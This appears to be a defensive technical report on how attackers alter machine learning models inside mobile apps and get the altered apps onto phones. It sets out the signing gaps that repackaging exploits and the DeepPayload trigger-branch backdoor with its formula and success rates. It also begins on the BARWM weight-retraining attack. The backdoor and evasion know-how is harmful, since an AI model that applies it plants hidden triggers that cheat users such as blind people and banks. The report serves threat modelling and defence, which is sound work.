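# Tampered mobile apps as a way to attack the machine learning models inside them

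## How a model is stored in an app and how the app reaches a phone

Many smartphone apps contain a machine learning model, which is a large set of numbers, learned from examples, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. A model that runs on the phone rather than on a company's server is called an on-device model. It reaches the phone as a file, and anyone who obtains the app can usually obtain the file too. An attacker can therefore take apart a published app, replace its model with a tampered one, and try to get the altered app onto other people's phones. The altered app looks like the original and mostly behaves like it.

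A tampered app can behave like the original because an altered model can still work well. The model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on on-device models and defences against them, gives the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. If the trigger is a small yellow sticker, the app reads every ordinary stop sign correctly but reports a speed limit when the sticker is on the sign, so testing it on signs without the sticker will not reveal the backdoor.

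Two invented apps serve as examples here. One is a banknote reader for blind people. The user holds a note in front of the camera and the phone speaks its value, with no internet connection. The other is a bank's app, which uses an on-device model to check the customer's face and then contacts the bank's server, which holds the accounts. If a tampered model in the banknote reader mistakes a five for a fifty, the user cannot see the note to catch the error. The bank can also run checks on its server, provided that the server does not simply accept whatever result the phone sends.

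### Why developers put models on phones

Google's documentation for LiteRT, the software that runs models in many Android apps, lists speed, privacy and offline use among the reasons to run a model on the phone, since no data has to travel to a server and back. Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) adds that the developer has no server to manage and pays nothing per request. All of these reasons apply to the banknote reader, whose user may be at a till in a basement shop with no signal. For the bank, privacy is probably the most important. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulation in finance and healthcare often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers.

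A model that runs on a phone has to be smaller and simpler than one in a data centre, because a phone has less memory and computing power and runs on a battery. Running the model on the phone also affects security. Tsiatsikas and colleagues count local processing as a gain, because it reduces exposure to attacks over the network and narrows the attack surface to the device. Huang and colleagues stress that the model has now left the developer's control, so its integrity becomes a concern after release as well as before it. Both points hold, because local processing makes the user's data safer but the model less safe. An attacker who wants to alter a model on a server must first break into the server, while one who wants to alter an on-device model can start by downloading the app.

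### A model file is data, not code

Ordinary software reaches the phone as compiled code, instructions that the phone can execute more or less directly. A model file instead describes a calculation, as *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains. It lists the model's layers, which are mathematical operations such as matrix multiplication, and holds the learned numbers (the weights and biases) used in them. A separate compiled library, the inference engine, reads the file and performs the operations.

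Many layers compute something of the form *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the input, *W* a table of weights and *b* a list of biases. The model file holds *W* and *b*, along with a note that this layer multiplies and then adds. The engine holds the code for multiplying and adding. If someone changes the numbers in *W*, the app gives different answers but its code stays the same, so a reviewer who looks only for suspicious code won't find the change. The engine needs a file in the right format, and the app needs inputs and outputs of the shape it expects, but a file with malicious weights can meet both requirements.

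There are few engines, and most of them are open source. Writing fast versions of each operation for every kind of chip is expensive, so companies share the work. LiteRT, which reads .tflite files, grew out of TensorFlow Lite and got its new name in 2024 (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *LiteRT*). Apple's long-standing equivalent is Core ML, which uses .mlmodel files that a developer's tools compile before use. In 2026 Apple added Core AI, which has its own format, .aimodel. Because so many apps use the same engines, a defender's check written for one engine's format will work on thousands of apps, but so will an attacker's tampering tool.

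### From training to the first banknote

The developer of the banknote reader uses a large computer to train a model on photographs of notes, or to adapt a model that somebody else has trained. The resulting model is in the format of a training framework such as PyTorch, and the developer then uses a conversion tool to turn it into a .tflite file.

Most developers then shrink it. The common method is quantisation, which replaces each 32-bit weight with a small integer, typically of 8 bits. Guyomard and colleagues give the rule. With a scale *s* and an offset *z*, a weight *w* becomes

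*q* = clip(round(*w*/*s* + *z*), −128, 127)

where "clip" forces the result into the range that 8 bits can hold. The engine can recover an approximate weight as *s*(*q* − *z*). If *s* is 0.01 and *z* is 0, a weight of 0.237 turns into the integer 24, which stands for 0.24. The weights take up a quarter of the space and the model loses a little precision. One consequence matters later: the file that ships is not, byte for byte, the file that came out of training. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will differ between the two, so a developer who wants a reference copy for later comparison has to keep the converted file.

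The developer's tools then build the app into a package, a single archive called an APK on Android and an IPA on iOS. According to *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), a typical APK contains compiled program code, a folder of native libraries, a folder of assets, the app's images and layouts, and a manifest with basic details about the app. The banknote model goes into the assets folder, alongside files such as sounds and fonts, and the inference engine goes into the libraries folder.

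The developer then signs the package and sends it to a store. Google Play now uses two keys, according to Google's *Use Play App Signing*. The developer signs the upload with an upload key, which shows Google where it came from. Google then generates the final APKs and signs them with the app signing key, which it normally holds itself. The user installs the app from the store or sideloads it, which means installing it from outside an app store, such as from a website or a file sent by a friend. Either way, Android checks the signature before completing the installation.

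When the user opens the app, its code finds the model file and passes it to the engine. The engine reads the structure and the weights, sets aside memory, and assigns the operations to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip. The app's code takes a picture from the camera, resizes it and rescales its colour values to suit the model. The engine then runs the calculation and produces a list of scores, one for each kind of banknote. The app looks up the highest score in a list of labels, and the phone says "twenty". The only check on the model file was the package signature, which the phone verified at installation.

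### What a signature proves

A signing key is a secret number that belongs to the developer. The signature made with it shows that a package comes from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since signing. According to the Android Open Source Project, since Android 7.0 the signature has covered a hash of the whole file except the block that holds the signature, so any modification, even to one weight in the banknote model, makes the signature invalid.

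A valid signature on an Android app shows that the package has not changed since it was signed, but does not show whether the signer is honest. Android accepts self-signed certificates, which developers can generate themselves, and no central authority takes part in the signature check. The phone checks the package against a certificate included in that same package. Someone who swaps the model breaks the original signature, but can remove it and sign the altered package with a new key. This is called repackaging, and the repackaged app passes the check.

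An update must carry the same signature as the installed app (Google, 2017), so a repackaged banknote reader cannot be installed over the genuine one. This helps people who already have the real app and keep it, but not new users or people who follow instructions to delete the old version first. It also fails if the attacker gets the signing key, in which case, Google warned, a third party could replace the authentic app.

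Assessors can still detect a fake by comparing its key's fingerprint with those the developer is known to use. A new app on Google Play has three valid fingerprints, because it receives two keys for phones with Android 17 or later, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers, and a separate key for older phones.

However, checking the signature does not detect tampering from before the app was signed. If the developer of the banknote reader started from a pre-trained model that already had a backdoor, the package is genuine and signed with the right key, but it still contains the backdoor.

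iOS is stricter about who may sign. Unless someone has removed the phone's restrictions (a jailbreak), it runs only apps whose signature traces back to a certificate from Apple, and Apple itself signs what the App Store delivers. A key that an attacker made at home is no use. The attacker needs a certificate that Apple has issued, for instance one meant for testing or for distributing apps inside a company, and Apple can revoke it. But Apple's signature is no more a verdict on the weights in a model file than Google's is.

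### Where the model sits

The banknote reader carries its model inside the package. This is the simplest arrangement and the one in which the package signature covers the model. It suits small models. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, by Li, Dang and colleagues, identified 56,682 apps that used AI among about 7.26 million Android apps. About 76% of these ran deep learning on the device, and the median size of those apps, including the model, was about 27 MB. The study's figures on frameworks stop at 2021, before language models came to phones. Its finding that app updates often leave the model unchanged probably still holds. Of 4,818 AI apps with updates, only 2,225 had a new model.

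Larger models tend to be downloaded after the app is installed. In Apple's Core AI demonstration, a developer adds two models to a language-learning app, one to cut objects out of photographs and one to write vocabulary cards. Bundling them would have added over 1 GB to every user's download, including for those who never open the feature, so the app fetches them only on request. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* lets Android developers deliver a model with the app, in the background afterward, or on demand. The phone installs a model that comes with the app as an APK and puts one that arrives later in the app's internal storage. Developers can also deliver models without the store's service. Apple's *Downloading and compiling a model on the user's device* describes apps that fetch a Core ML model over the network, perhaps a different one for each region, and compile it on the phone.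 The package signature does not cover a file that was never in the package, so if the bank's app downloads its face model from the bank's own server, the model's safety depends on the checks that the bank's developers wrote for the download.

An app may also contain no model and use one that belongs to the operating system. SafetyCore, the Android service that Guyomard and colleagues studied, detects nudity in images for other apps, though only Google Messages used it at the time of their study. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on a virtual test device with iOS 26.1, for jobs from filtering text messages to managing power. Some of Apple's system models are part of the signed system volume, a read-only area that the phone verifies when it starts, and others are downloaded separately. Repackaging an app does not alter system models,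 because they are not in the app, but it can make the app use a different model instead.

Shared models matter more now that apps use language models, which are very large files for a phone. Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). In August, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that the newest version ran on only seven phone models. On the iPhone, developers have direct access to the model behind Apple's own AI features, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. Apple describes two on-device models in its current generation, one with 3 billion parameters (learned numbers) and one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time.

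Some developers still supply their own language model. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, needed a model to write hints for an Android word game and rejected the one built into the system because it was a single fixed model with few settings and ran only on selected phones. The game instead offers two openly available models, a 614 MB file for phones with at least 2 GB of memory and a 2.6 GB file for phones with at least 8 GB. After five days of development, the model only wrote three short hints per word.

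The typical on-device model is probably still a small one that works on images. Google's *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms* reports that over 100,000 apps use LiteRT. In a sample of Android apps published between 2019 and 2023, Liu and colleagues found that computer vision accounted for 55% of the AI components, with object detection the most common task. The banknote reader and the bank's face check are computer vision models, as are most of the models in published tampering experiments.

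## The routes by which a tampered model can reach a phone

Getting a tampered model onto somebody else's phone is harder than making one. A developer deciding which defences to build should start with a threat model, which is a written account of what an attacker might want, what the attacker would have to control to get it, and who could notice the attack.

For an app with an on-device model, the first things to write down are the decision that depends on the model's output and who loses if that decision is wrong, because the loser's identity affects whose phone the attacker can use. In the banknote reader, a blind person decides whether to accept a note as a twenty. If the decision is wrong, that person loses money to someone who hands over a marked note, so the attacker has to get the altered app onto the blind person's phone. In the bank's app, the bank decides whether the person holding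 the phone may use the account, and it may lose money to the phone's owner. A fraudster with a stolen password can run an altered copy of the bank's app on their own phone without tricking anyone into installing it, so advising customers to avoid suspicious apps does nothing to prevent this attack.

The developer then follows the model file from its origin until the inference engine reads it, and lists everyone who could replace it on the way. For the banknote reader, the list includes the publisher of the pre-trained model, whoever wrote the app's libraries, anyone with access to the build machine, the holder of the signing key, the store and the maker of the phone. The bank also has to list the server its app downloads the face model from. The developer should note who would notice a replacement at each entry, and look first at the entries where nobody would.

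A supply-chain compromise is an attack through something that the victim trusts and receives from others. *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the stages at which this can happen. They include development tools, source code, libraries, update channels, infected system images, counterfeit products and intercepted shipments. The list helps app developers find gaps in their defences, since they can easily forget the stages that concern the phone itself.

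### Before or after signing

The main difference between the routes is whether someone tampered with the model before or after the developer signed the app. If it was before, the signature is still valid and every user receives the tampered model. Comparing the model with the developer's reference copy may not help, because that copy may contain the same backdoor. Someone has to examine the model itself, and the developer is best placed to do that.

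If the model changed after signing, the developer still has a clean copy. Comparing its hash with that of the altered file will show that the two differ, even if nobody can tell what the altered weights do. This is much easier than analyzing the weights, but somebody has to get hold of the altered file and make the comparison.

Two routes fit this division less neatly. An attacker on the build machine can swap the model after the developer has converted it but before the tools sign the package. The signature will be valid, but comparing the model with a reference copy kept on a different machine will reveal the swap. An attacker with a stolen signing key can change the app after its release and still give it a valid signature, so again only comparing the model files can detect the tampering.

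The table lists the routes. In the table, attestation means a signed statement to a server, from the phone or its platform, about which app is running and the device's condition.

| Model changed | Route | What the attacker must already control | Who could notice | Defence that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Bad pre-trained model | A model that the developer chooses to build on, or the account that publishes it | The developer, by examining the model before use | Vetting the model and its origin |
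| Before signing | Compromised third-party library | A library that the developer includes in the app | The developer, or a reviewer who examines the library's code | Careful choice and review of libraries |
| Before signing | Compromised build system | The machine or account that assembles the app | The developer, by checking the finished package | Comparing the packaged model with a reference copy kept elsewhere |
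| Before signing | Dishonest update | The developer's own account, as owner or buyer of the app | Store reviewers, and assessors who compare versions | Store review, and a fresh assessment when the model changes |
| After signing | Repackaged copy in a store or for sideloading | A copy of the public app and a way to get people to install the altered one | The developer, the store, or an assessor who checks the signing key's fingerprint | Store review, signature checks, attestation |
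| After signing | Stolen signing key | The key and a way to distribute the app | The developer, on finding a release that the developer did not make | Protecting and replacing the key, comparing models |
| After signing | Model download replaced | The network connection or the server that holds the model | The server's operator, or the app if it checks the file | Checking the file against a hash or signature that the attacker cannot also replace |
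| After signing | Model file left in shared storage | Another app on the phone with permission to write there | The app, if it checks the file at every load | Private storage and a check at loading |
| After signing | Software preinstalled on the phone | Part of the factory, the firmware build or the resale chain | Security researchers, or a server that receives an attestation | Care in buying phones, attestation |

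The row on libraries includes attacks that leave the original model file in the package untouched. A library runs inside the app with all of the app's permissions, so a malicious one could give the engine a different model. An assessor who looks only at the original file would find nothing wrong.

A dishonest update can come from a developer who planned it from the start or from someone who bought a popular app. MITRE describes ordinary malware that works this way, where a clean app first gains users and permissions and a later update adds the malicious change. The phone accepts the update because the signature matches. Assessors therefore have a reason to record the model's hash as well as the app's version number.

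Several apps can use a phone's shared storage, and MITRE calls attacks through it "adversary-in-the-disk". In MITRE's description, which Glexia reproduces, a malicious app asks for access to the user's media files and then alters data that another app keeps in the same place. Apps commonly make this request, so it raises little suspicion. Newer versions of Android restrict such access, and an app that keeps its model in its own private storage avoids most of the problem.

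### A demonstration in which the delivery was assumed

The best-known account of the whole attack is a case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion catalogue to ATT&CK that covers attacks on AI systems. The case has the identifier AML.CS0013 and the title "Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps". It describes the work behind *DeepPayload* (2021), a paper by Yuanchun Li, Jiayi Hua and three co-authors. MITRE divides the attack into ten steps:

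1. The researchers searched Google Play for apps likely to contain deep learning models.
2. They downloaded the apps, picked out those with signs of TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite, and extracted the models.
3. They now had full access to the models, though in compiled form.
4. They developed a backdoor for finished models, which detects a visual trigger and then overrides the model's answer.
5. They added the backdoor to the models and put the altered models back into the app packages.
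6. They confirmed that the app did not crash and that the backdoor recognised its trigger.
7. The altered app reaches the victim's phone.
8. Someone places the trigger where the phone's camera will see it.
9. The attacker needs access only to the physical surroundings at this stage, and not to the phone.
10. The trigger appears in front of the camera and the app's own model no longer decides the answer.

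The researchers identified 54 vulnerable apps, including some for cash recognition and face authentication, so the two invented apps in this report have real counterparts. Nothing in the case suggests that the altered apps reached the public. MITRE labels the case an "Exercise", as it does other demonstrations by researchers, and uses "Incident" for events such as a real theft of data.

Step 7 is initial access, in which an attacker first gets a foothold in the victim's system. The researchers reported nothing for this step. MITRE writes that the malicious package "would need to be installed" on victims' devices through a supply-chain compromise, but doesn't specify which kind. The case is good evidence that a competent attacker can alter the models in published apps, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to get the altered apps onto other people's phones.

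MITRE's classification of step 7 could also mislead an assessor. It files the step under a technique called "Model", whose definition concerns organisations that download an outside model and adapt it with their own data. In that route, the tampering happens before the developer signs the app, whereas the researchers repackaged apps that had already been signed. An assessor who relied on the definition alone would vet the developer's pre-trained models and might never look for altered copies of the app. ATT&CK's "Replacement of legitimate software with modified versions" is a closer match.

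### What real attackers have delivered

Criminals have used several of these routes to deliver ordinary malware. The incidents below provide evidence about step 7 but little about the other nine steps, because none of the payloads resembled a backdoored vision model.

The best-documented case of a malicious library inside store apps is SparkCat, which the security company Kaspersky discovered in late 2024. It steals cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases, which people sometimes keep as screenshots. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported that infected apps had been downloaded more than 242,000 times from Google Play, and that this was the first such stealer found in Apple's App Store. Some of the apps appeared to be bait, but others were legitimate food delivery, news and wallet apps. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* does not establish how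 the code got into the legitimate apps, but gives a compromised third-party component as one possibility. In April 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported a new variant in two apps on the App Store and one on Google Play.

SparkCat shows that a harmful component can pass review at both app stores inside an app that people have good reason to install. It is weaker evidence for a compromise of the developer's suppliers, because it remains unclear whether the developers of the legitimate apps were themselves victims. The malware searched users' photos for cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases with text recognition software built on Google's ML Kit library. The attackers needed that software's model to work correctly, so they used it as a tool rather than tampering with it.

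Attackers have also reached the tools developers use to build models. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework for training models. According to MITRE, Linux users who installed the preview version of PyTorch during a five-day period could receive the malicious package, which collected files and login keys and sent them to the attacker. Someone who trained a banknote model on an affected machine could also have lost the keys to the build system, although nobody has reported that the attacker used stolen keys to alter a model.

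A compromised build of firmware, the system software that a device's maker installs, can affect the whole device. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* (2026) describes Keenadu, malware that Kaspersky found in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* reports Kaspersky's conclusion that the malicious library entered during the firmware build rather than later through a compromised update server. Keenadu loads a copy of itself into the memory of every app on the tablet.

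Keenadu is added before the tablet's maker signs the software, but it affects an app only after the app's developer has signed it, so the developer's signature can't prevent it. Keenadu's code could in principle alter a model in memory after the app had verified the model file. A check inside the app is therefore not enough, and the last row of the table lists attestation and careful buying as defenses.

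Midnight Mimosa, which the Romanian company Bitdefender reported on 8 October 2026, is the most recent large case of preinstalled malware. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Bitdefender saw it on thousands of phones in more than 150 countries over roughly two years. Many were cheap, unbranded or counterfeit phones sold through mainstream online marketplaces. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) names Doogee and Cubot devices among those affected, and explains that the malware is hard to remove because it sits in the system partition, the part of storage that holds the operating system.

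The Midnight Mimosa malware can install and remove apps and grant them permissions without asking the phone's owner. It mainly uses these abilities for advertising fraud, installing apps that pose as weather or note-taking tools and load real advertisements in invisible windows. Before some of these installations, it temporarily disables the Google Play Store, possibly to avoid detection. Malware with the same abilities could deliver a tampered model by removing the genuine app and then installing a repackaged one, which would avoid the signature check on updates. Bitdefender did not report that Midnight Mimosa had done this to any app containing a model.

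Nobody has established who put the malware in the firmware. Bitdefender's candidates include the manufacturer, a company that assembled the firmware, a logistics partner and some other intermediary. Some of the firmware was signed with certificates in a Chinese company's name, but Bitdefender says this does not prove that the company knew about the malware. A bank would therefore have trouble using a list of guilty suppliers to keep its app off such phones.

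A closer parallel to a tampered model comes from an earlier batch of cheap phones. ThaiCERT's *Cheap Android Phones from China Found Preloaded with Trojanized WhatsApp and Telegram* (2025) summarises findings by the security company Doctor Web. The phones came with altered copies of the two messaging apps already installed. When a user copied the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, the malware replaced it with the attacker's address, so the payment went to the attacker. A tampered model in a banknote reader could similarly change one important piece of information, by announcing a five as a fifty, but it would not need malicious code to do so.

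Fake apps reach people through app stores and direct downloads. ThaiCERT's *New Spyware “SparkKitty” Found on App Store and Play Store* (2025) reports that Kaspersky found the SparkKitty spyware in apps on both official stores, and that its makers also hid it in fake versions of popular apps such as TikTok. MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018) lists dozens of examples of malware installed from outside the official stores. NGate, which steals money through a phone's contactless payment chip, spread through fake bank websites. Apple's certificate requirement is an obstacle for repackagers, but YiSpecter's makers overcame it by signing their malware with certificates that Apple issues for distributing apps inside companies, which let it reach iPhones that hadn't been jailbroken.

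MITRE considers this route hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary system features. It suggests that companies that manage their employees' phones match each newly installed app to the source of its package. MITRE dropped the technique from ATT&CK after version 11 and restored it in the version of 13 October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026).

Attackers have used Hugging Face, a platform where people publish machine learning models and datasets, to store a malicious Android app. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker watch and control a phone from elsewhere. Victims sideloaded a supposed security app called TrustBastion, probably after seeing an advertisement that claimed their phone was infected. The app then demanded an update, in a window that resembled Google's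 own, and downloaded the trojan from a Hugging Face dataset. According to Bitdefender, the attackers chose Hugging Face because downloads from a well-known domain attract less suspicion.

That attack did not involve a model, but it shows apps that download models that a file from a familiar address can still be malicious. The attackers also kept producing slightly different versions of the trojan, with more than 6,000 changes to the repository in about 29 days, so that lists of known bad hashes would miss them. This trick does not work against an app that compares the file's hash with that of a reference copy, because the app rejects any file whose hash doesn't match.

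The other incident did involve model files. MITRE records that in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a connection to the attacker when somebody loaded them. The platform's scanner had not flagged them. They used pickle, a Python file format whose files can run code when a program opens them. This harms the developer who loads the model on a computer, and endangers the app's users only indirectly. The incident shows that attackers plant malicious models where developers look for models. ATLAS also includes an exercise that is closer to a backdoor. Researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it gave a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* examines the same risk with further demonstrations.

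There is less evidence for replaced downloads. MITRE's list of supply-chain stages includes tampering with update and distribution channels, and ATLAS includes an exercise in which Trend Micro found over 8,000 exposed registries, which store packaged server software. Outsiders could write to about 70% of the registries, and the researchers found more than 1,000 different AI models inside. An attacker could have replaced those models. The exercise did not concern phone apps, and it does not report how many models, if any, attackers had replaced.

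### No reported case with a backdoored model

Searches, which were not exhaustive, found many experiments but no reported case of an attacker delivering a backdoored model to real users inside a mobile app.

How much this means is debatable. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, note that few studies have looked at backdoors in models that real apps use, so researchers may not have looked in the right place. A backdoored model would also be hard to notice, because it contacts no server and a victim who gets one wrong answer will probably blame the app's quality. On the other hand, security companies analyse mobile malware in great detail, and the *DeepPayload* method was published almost six years ago. If criminals were using altered models widely, somebody would probably have found one. The attack is most likely rare or absent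 so far, but a few targeted cases could have gone unseen.

### Would an attacker bother with the model?

Someone who can get a malicious app onto a phone seems to have easier attacks available than altering a model. The incidents support this. TrustBastion's trojan recorded the screen and showed fake login pages for Alipay and WeChat, and Midnight Mimosa earns money from advertisements whenever the phone is on. Both work on any victim, anywhere. A banknote backdoor makes money only if a person with a marked note meets a customer with the altered app, so it is a poor way to take money from many strangers.

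Even an attacker who wants the app to give a wrong answer has alternatives to tampering with the model. The altered app could contain a few lines of code that change "five" to "fifty" just before the phone speaks. *Beyond the Model* (2023) presents an attack that, without changing the model, targets the processing an Android app applies to its data before the model receives it.

A changed model needs no new permissions. The banknote reader already has access to the camera, and its altered copy requests nothing more. By contrast, TrustBastion's trojan needed the user to turn on Accessibility Services, a feature meant for people with disabilities, and to permit screen recording and windows on top of other apps. SparkCat has to request access to the photo gallery. A careful user can refuse such requests, and a reviewer can question them.

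Second, the change needs no new code. MITRE advises defenders to look for known apps that suddenly use new permissions, new system functions or unfamiliar network addresses. A backdoored model in the banknote reader produces none of these signs. Someone who compared the program with the original would see the attacker's few lines of code and understand what they did. Comparing two model files shows thousands of changed numbers, or some added layers, which take more skill to interpret.

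Finally, an attacker can use a tampered model to target a decision in the physical world, such as whether a particular door opens or a particular face matches. A sticker on a banknote or a pair of glasses in front of the bank's camera is enough to trigger the model. The attacker doesn't have to send a command to the phone or know which phone it is, and the trigger leaves no trace on the network.

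The strength of these replies depends on the route. They are weak for a phone with Midnight Mimosa, because its operators already have every permission they want and can install any code. They are better for a repackaged app, but still incomplete. The altered copy may have no suspicious permissions or code, but it has the wrong signature, so an assessor who checks the signing key's fingerprint will catch it without looking at the model.

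The objection also assumes that the attacker can install an app, but on some routes the attacker controls only the model. Someone who publishes a backdoored pre-trained model cannot add code to the banknote reader if the file format holds only data, and has to wait for the developer to build the model into the app. Someone who breaks into the bank's model server can replace the face model for every customer who downloads it, but cannot change the app. A tampered model is the only option for these attackers, so the comparison with easier attacks does not apply to them. The developer of the banknote reader should therefore look first at where the pre-trained model came from, and the bank should look first at what its app checks after downloading the face model.

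## What a tampered model does and what the experiments measured

Researchers have published three main ways to make the model in a phone app give wrong answers. An attacker can add a small second network to the model file, keep the model's structure but change its weights, or change only the code that prepares pictures for the model. The table shows what a reviewer would find when comparing the altered app with the genuine one.

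| What the attacker changes | Hash of the model file | Structure of the model | The app's code | Results when no trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a branch to the model | Different | Extra layers and a second path from input to output | Same | Slightly less accurate |
| Retrains the weights | Different | Same | Same | About as accurate on average, worse for some models |
| Alters the processing of the input | Same | Same | Different | Visibly broken in the published tests |

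Nearly every experiment measured clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with a trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker wants a high success rate, but also wants clean accuracy to stay close to the original model's so that nobody notices the change.

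### An added branch

The attack in *DeepPayload* imitates an old kind of malicious program that behaves normally until it receives a secret word. A program can do this with a single "if" statement. An ordinary neural network has no such statement, because the engine that runs it performs the same operations on every input, so *DeepPayload* builds a substitute out of basic arithmetic.

In the altered model, each picture takes two paths. One leads through the original layers, which stay as they were. The other leads through a trigger detector, a small network that estimates how likely it is that the trigger is in the picture. A selector then combines the results:

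*y* = *m*·*t* + (1 − *m*)·*f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *f*(*x*) is the original model's answer, and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. The value *m* is 1 if the detector's estimate is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the banknote reader recognizes fives, tens, twenties and fifties, and the user points the camera at a five. The original layers might produce the scores (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01). The attacker has set *t* to (0, 0, 0, 1), which means "certainly a fifty". If the note has no sticker, *m* is 0, so the first term vanishes and the phone says "five". Adding the attacker's sticker changes *m* to 1, so the second term vanishes and the phone says "fifty", even though the original layers still classify the note correctly.

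The bank's face check needs a different *t*. A face model usually turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the app lets the person in if that embedding is close enough to the one stored for the owner. The attacker therefore sets *t* to the owner's embedding, which they can compute with only a photo of the owner and a copy of the model. A fraudster who runs the altered app on their own phone may not need a trigger, because no customer is there to notice that the model accepts everybody.

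The attacker does not need the app's training data or an understanding of the original layers. They can build the detector from a handful of photos of the trigger and a public collection of pictures, then add the same detector to many different image models.

The detector has 30,625 parameters. MobileNetV2, a common image model for phones, has 3.5 million, so adding the detector makes it about 0.9% larger. At four bytes per parameter, that is roughly 120 kB on top of 14 MB, too little for anyone to notice from the file size. The change is much easier to see in the model's structure, which now has a second route from the input to the output, ending in a selector and a fixed answer written into the file. Wei and colleagues criticise the attack for being so easy to see in a diagram of the model.

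If a developer unknowingly starts from a pre-trained model with such a branch, further training may not remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of malicious changes to model structure, reports that these changes survive retraining on clean data because training adjusts the weights but leaves the extra branch in place.

### How often the branch worked

The researchers asked 30 people to take 12 photos each, divided between indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and portraits. A quarter of the photos had no trigger. Each of the others showed an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. The participants made their own trigger objects, and each detector had been trained on only five photos of its trigger.

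| Trigger | Photos judged correctly (accuracy) | Triggers detected (recall) | Alarms that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a screen | 93.5% | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Hand-written T | 78.5% | 58.1% | 98.0% |
| Face mask | 81.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |

The paper's summary gives a 93.5% success rate for triggering the backdoor, but that figure also counts the trigger-free photos that the detector correctly ignored. The attack success rate is the recall, so it was 89.3% at best. The samples were small, with at most 90 photos containing each trigger and 90 containing none.

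The detector's best result was for a trigger shown on a phone screen, which is the least relevant case for the banknote reader because an attacker can't easily attach a phone screen to a note. Writing on the note is more practical, but the detector missed about four in ten handwritten triggers. When it misses one, the phone says "five" while the attacker is claiming to hand over a fifty. Each participant wrote their own T, though, and an attacker might do better by printing one sticker and using it every time. Detection of the letter ranged from 44.8% in indoor photos to 72.4% in portraits. More training photos of the trigger also help, though for the alert icon accuracy stopped improving at about ten.

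The small detector did better than a much bigger one. The researchers adapted a MobileNetV2 with about 2.26 million parameters to the same job, and it found only 69.0% of the icons, 38.4% of the letters and 46.3% of the masks. Their small detector keeps the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so it can react to a trigger that is small and off to one side.

The researchers added the icon detector to five well-known image models to measure its effect on them. It added 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds per picture to models that took 29 to 192 milliseconds. They measured this on a server's processor, and a cheap phone would probably take longer, though still not long enough for a user to notice. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary pictures fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

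The paper attributes these losses to false alarms, in which the detector reports a trigger that isn't there. The losses correspond to a false alarm on roughly one to two pictures in a hundred. If that rate held for banknotes, a person who checked ten notes a day would hear a wrong "fifty" about once a week, and would probably blame the app. The paper does not repeat the measurement with the other triggers. The mask would have done worse, because its precision in the users' photos implies false alarms on more than one in ten trigger-free pictures.

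A one-point loss in accuracy is also hard for an outsider to detect, because a test on 2,000 random pictures has a standard error of about one point for a model that is right about 70% of the time. The researchers could see the difference because they ran the original and altered models side by side, which a reviewer with only the altered copy could not do.

The paper also shows the attack working in three real apps. A traffic-sign app identified a stop sign with a sticker as a no-stopping sign. A simple face authentication app identified a person holding a hand-written sign as a different person, chosen in advance. An app that reads cash aloud for visually impaired people identified a 20-euro note with a hand-written mark as 500 Hungarian forints, which is worth less than two euros. Each result is a single screenshot, so these examples show that the attack can work in a finished app but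 not how often it does. A thief paying with a marked note would want the app to announce a higher value instead, which would only require changing *t*.

### Retrained weights

BARWM, a more recent attack by Wei and colleagues, hides the backdoor in the model's weights instead of adding an extra path.

Retraining a model takes more work, because the model file in an app is normally in a form that an engine can run but not train. The researchers copied the layers and weights into a trainable model, checked that it gave the same answers as the original, retrained it and converted it back. The conversion is rarely an obstacle. Tsiatsikas and colleagues' framework converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models into a form that attackers can analyse in the same way as a model under training. The attacker also needs suitable pictures to retrain the model, because the developer's training data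 is not in the app. Wei and colleagues read the model's list of labels and collected their own pictures.

The trigger is also unusual because it differs from picture to picture. A separate network hides a short piece of text in a picture by slightly changing many pixels, and the changes depend on the picture. The researchers marked some of the training pictures this way and gave them all the attacker's label. During retraining, the model learned to give that label whenever the hidden text was present.

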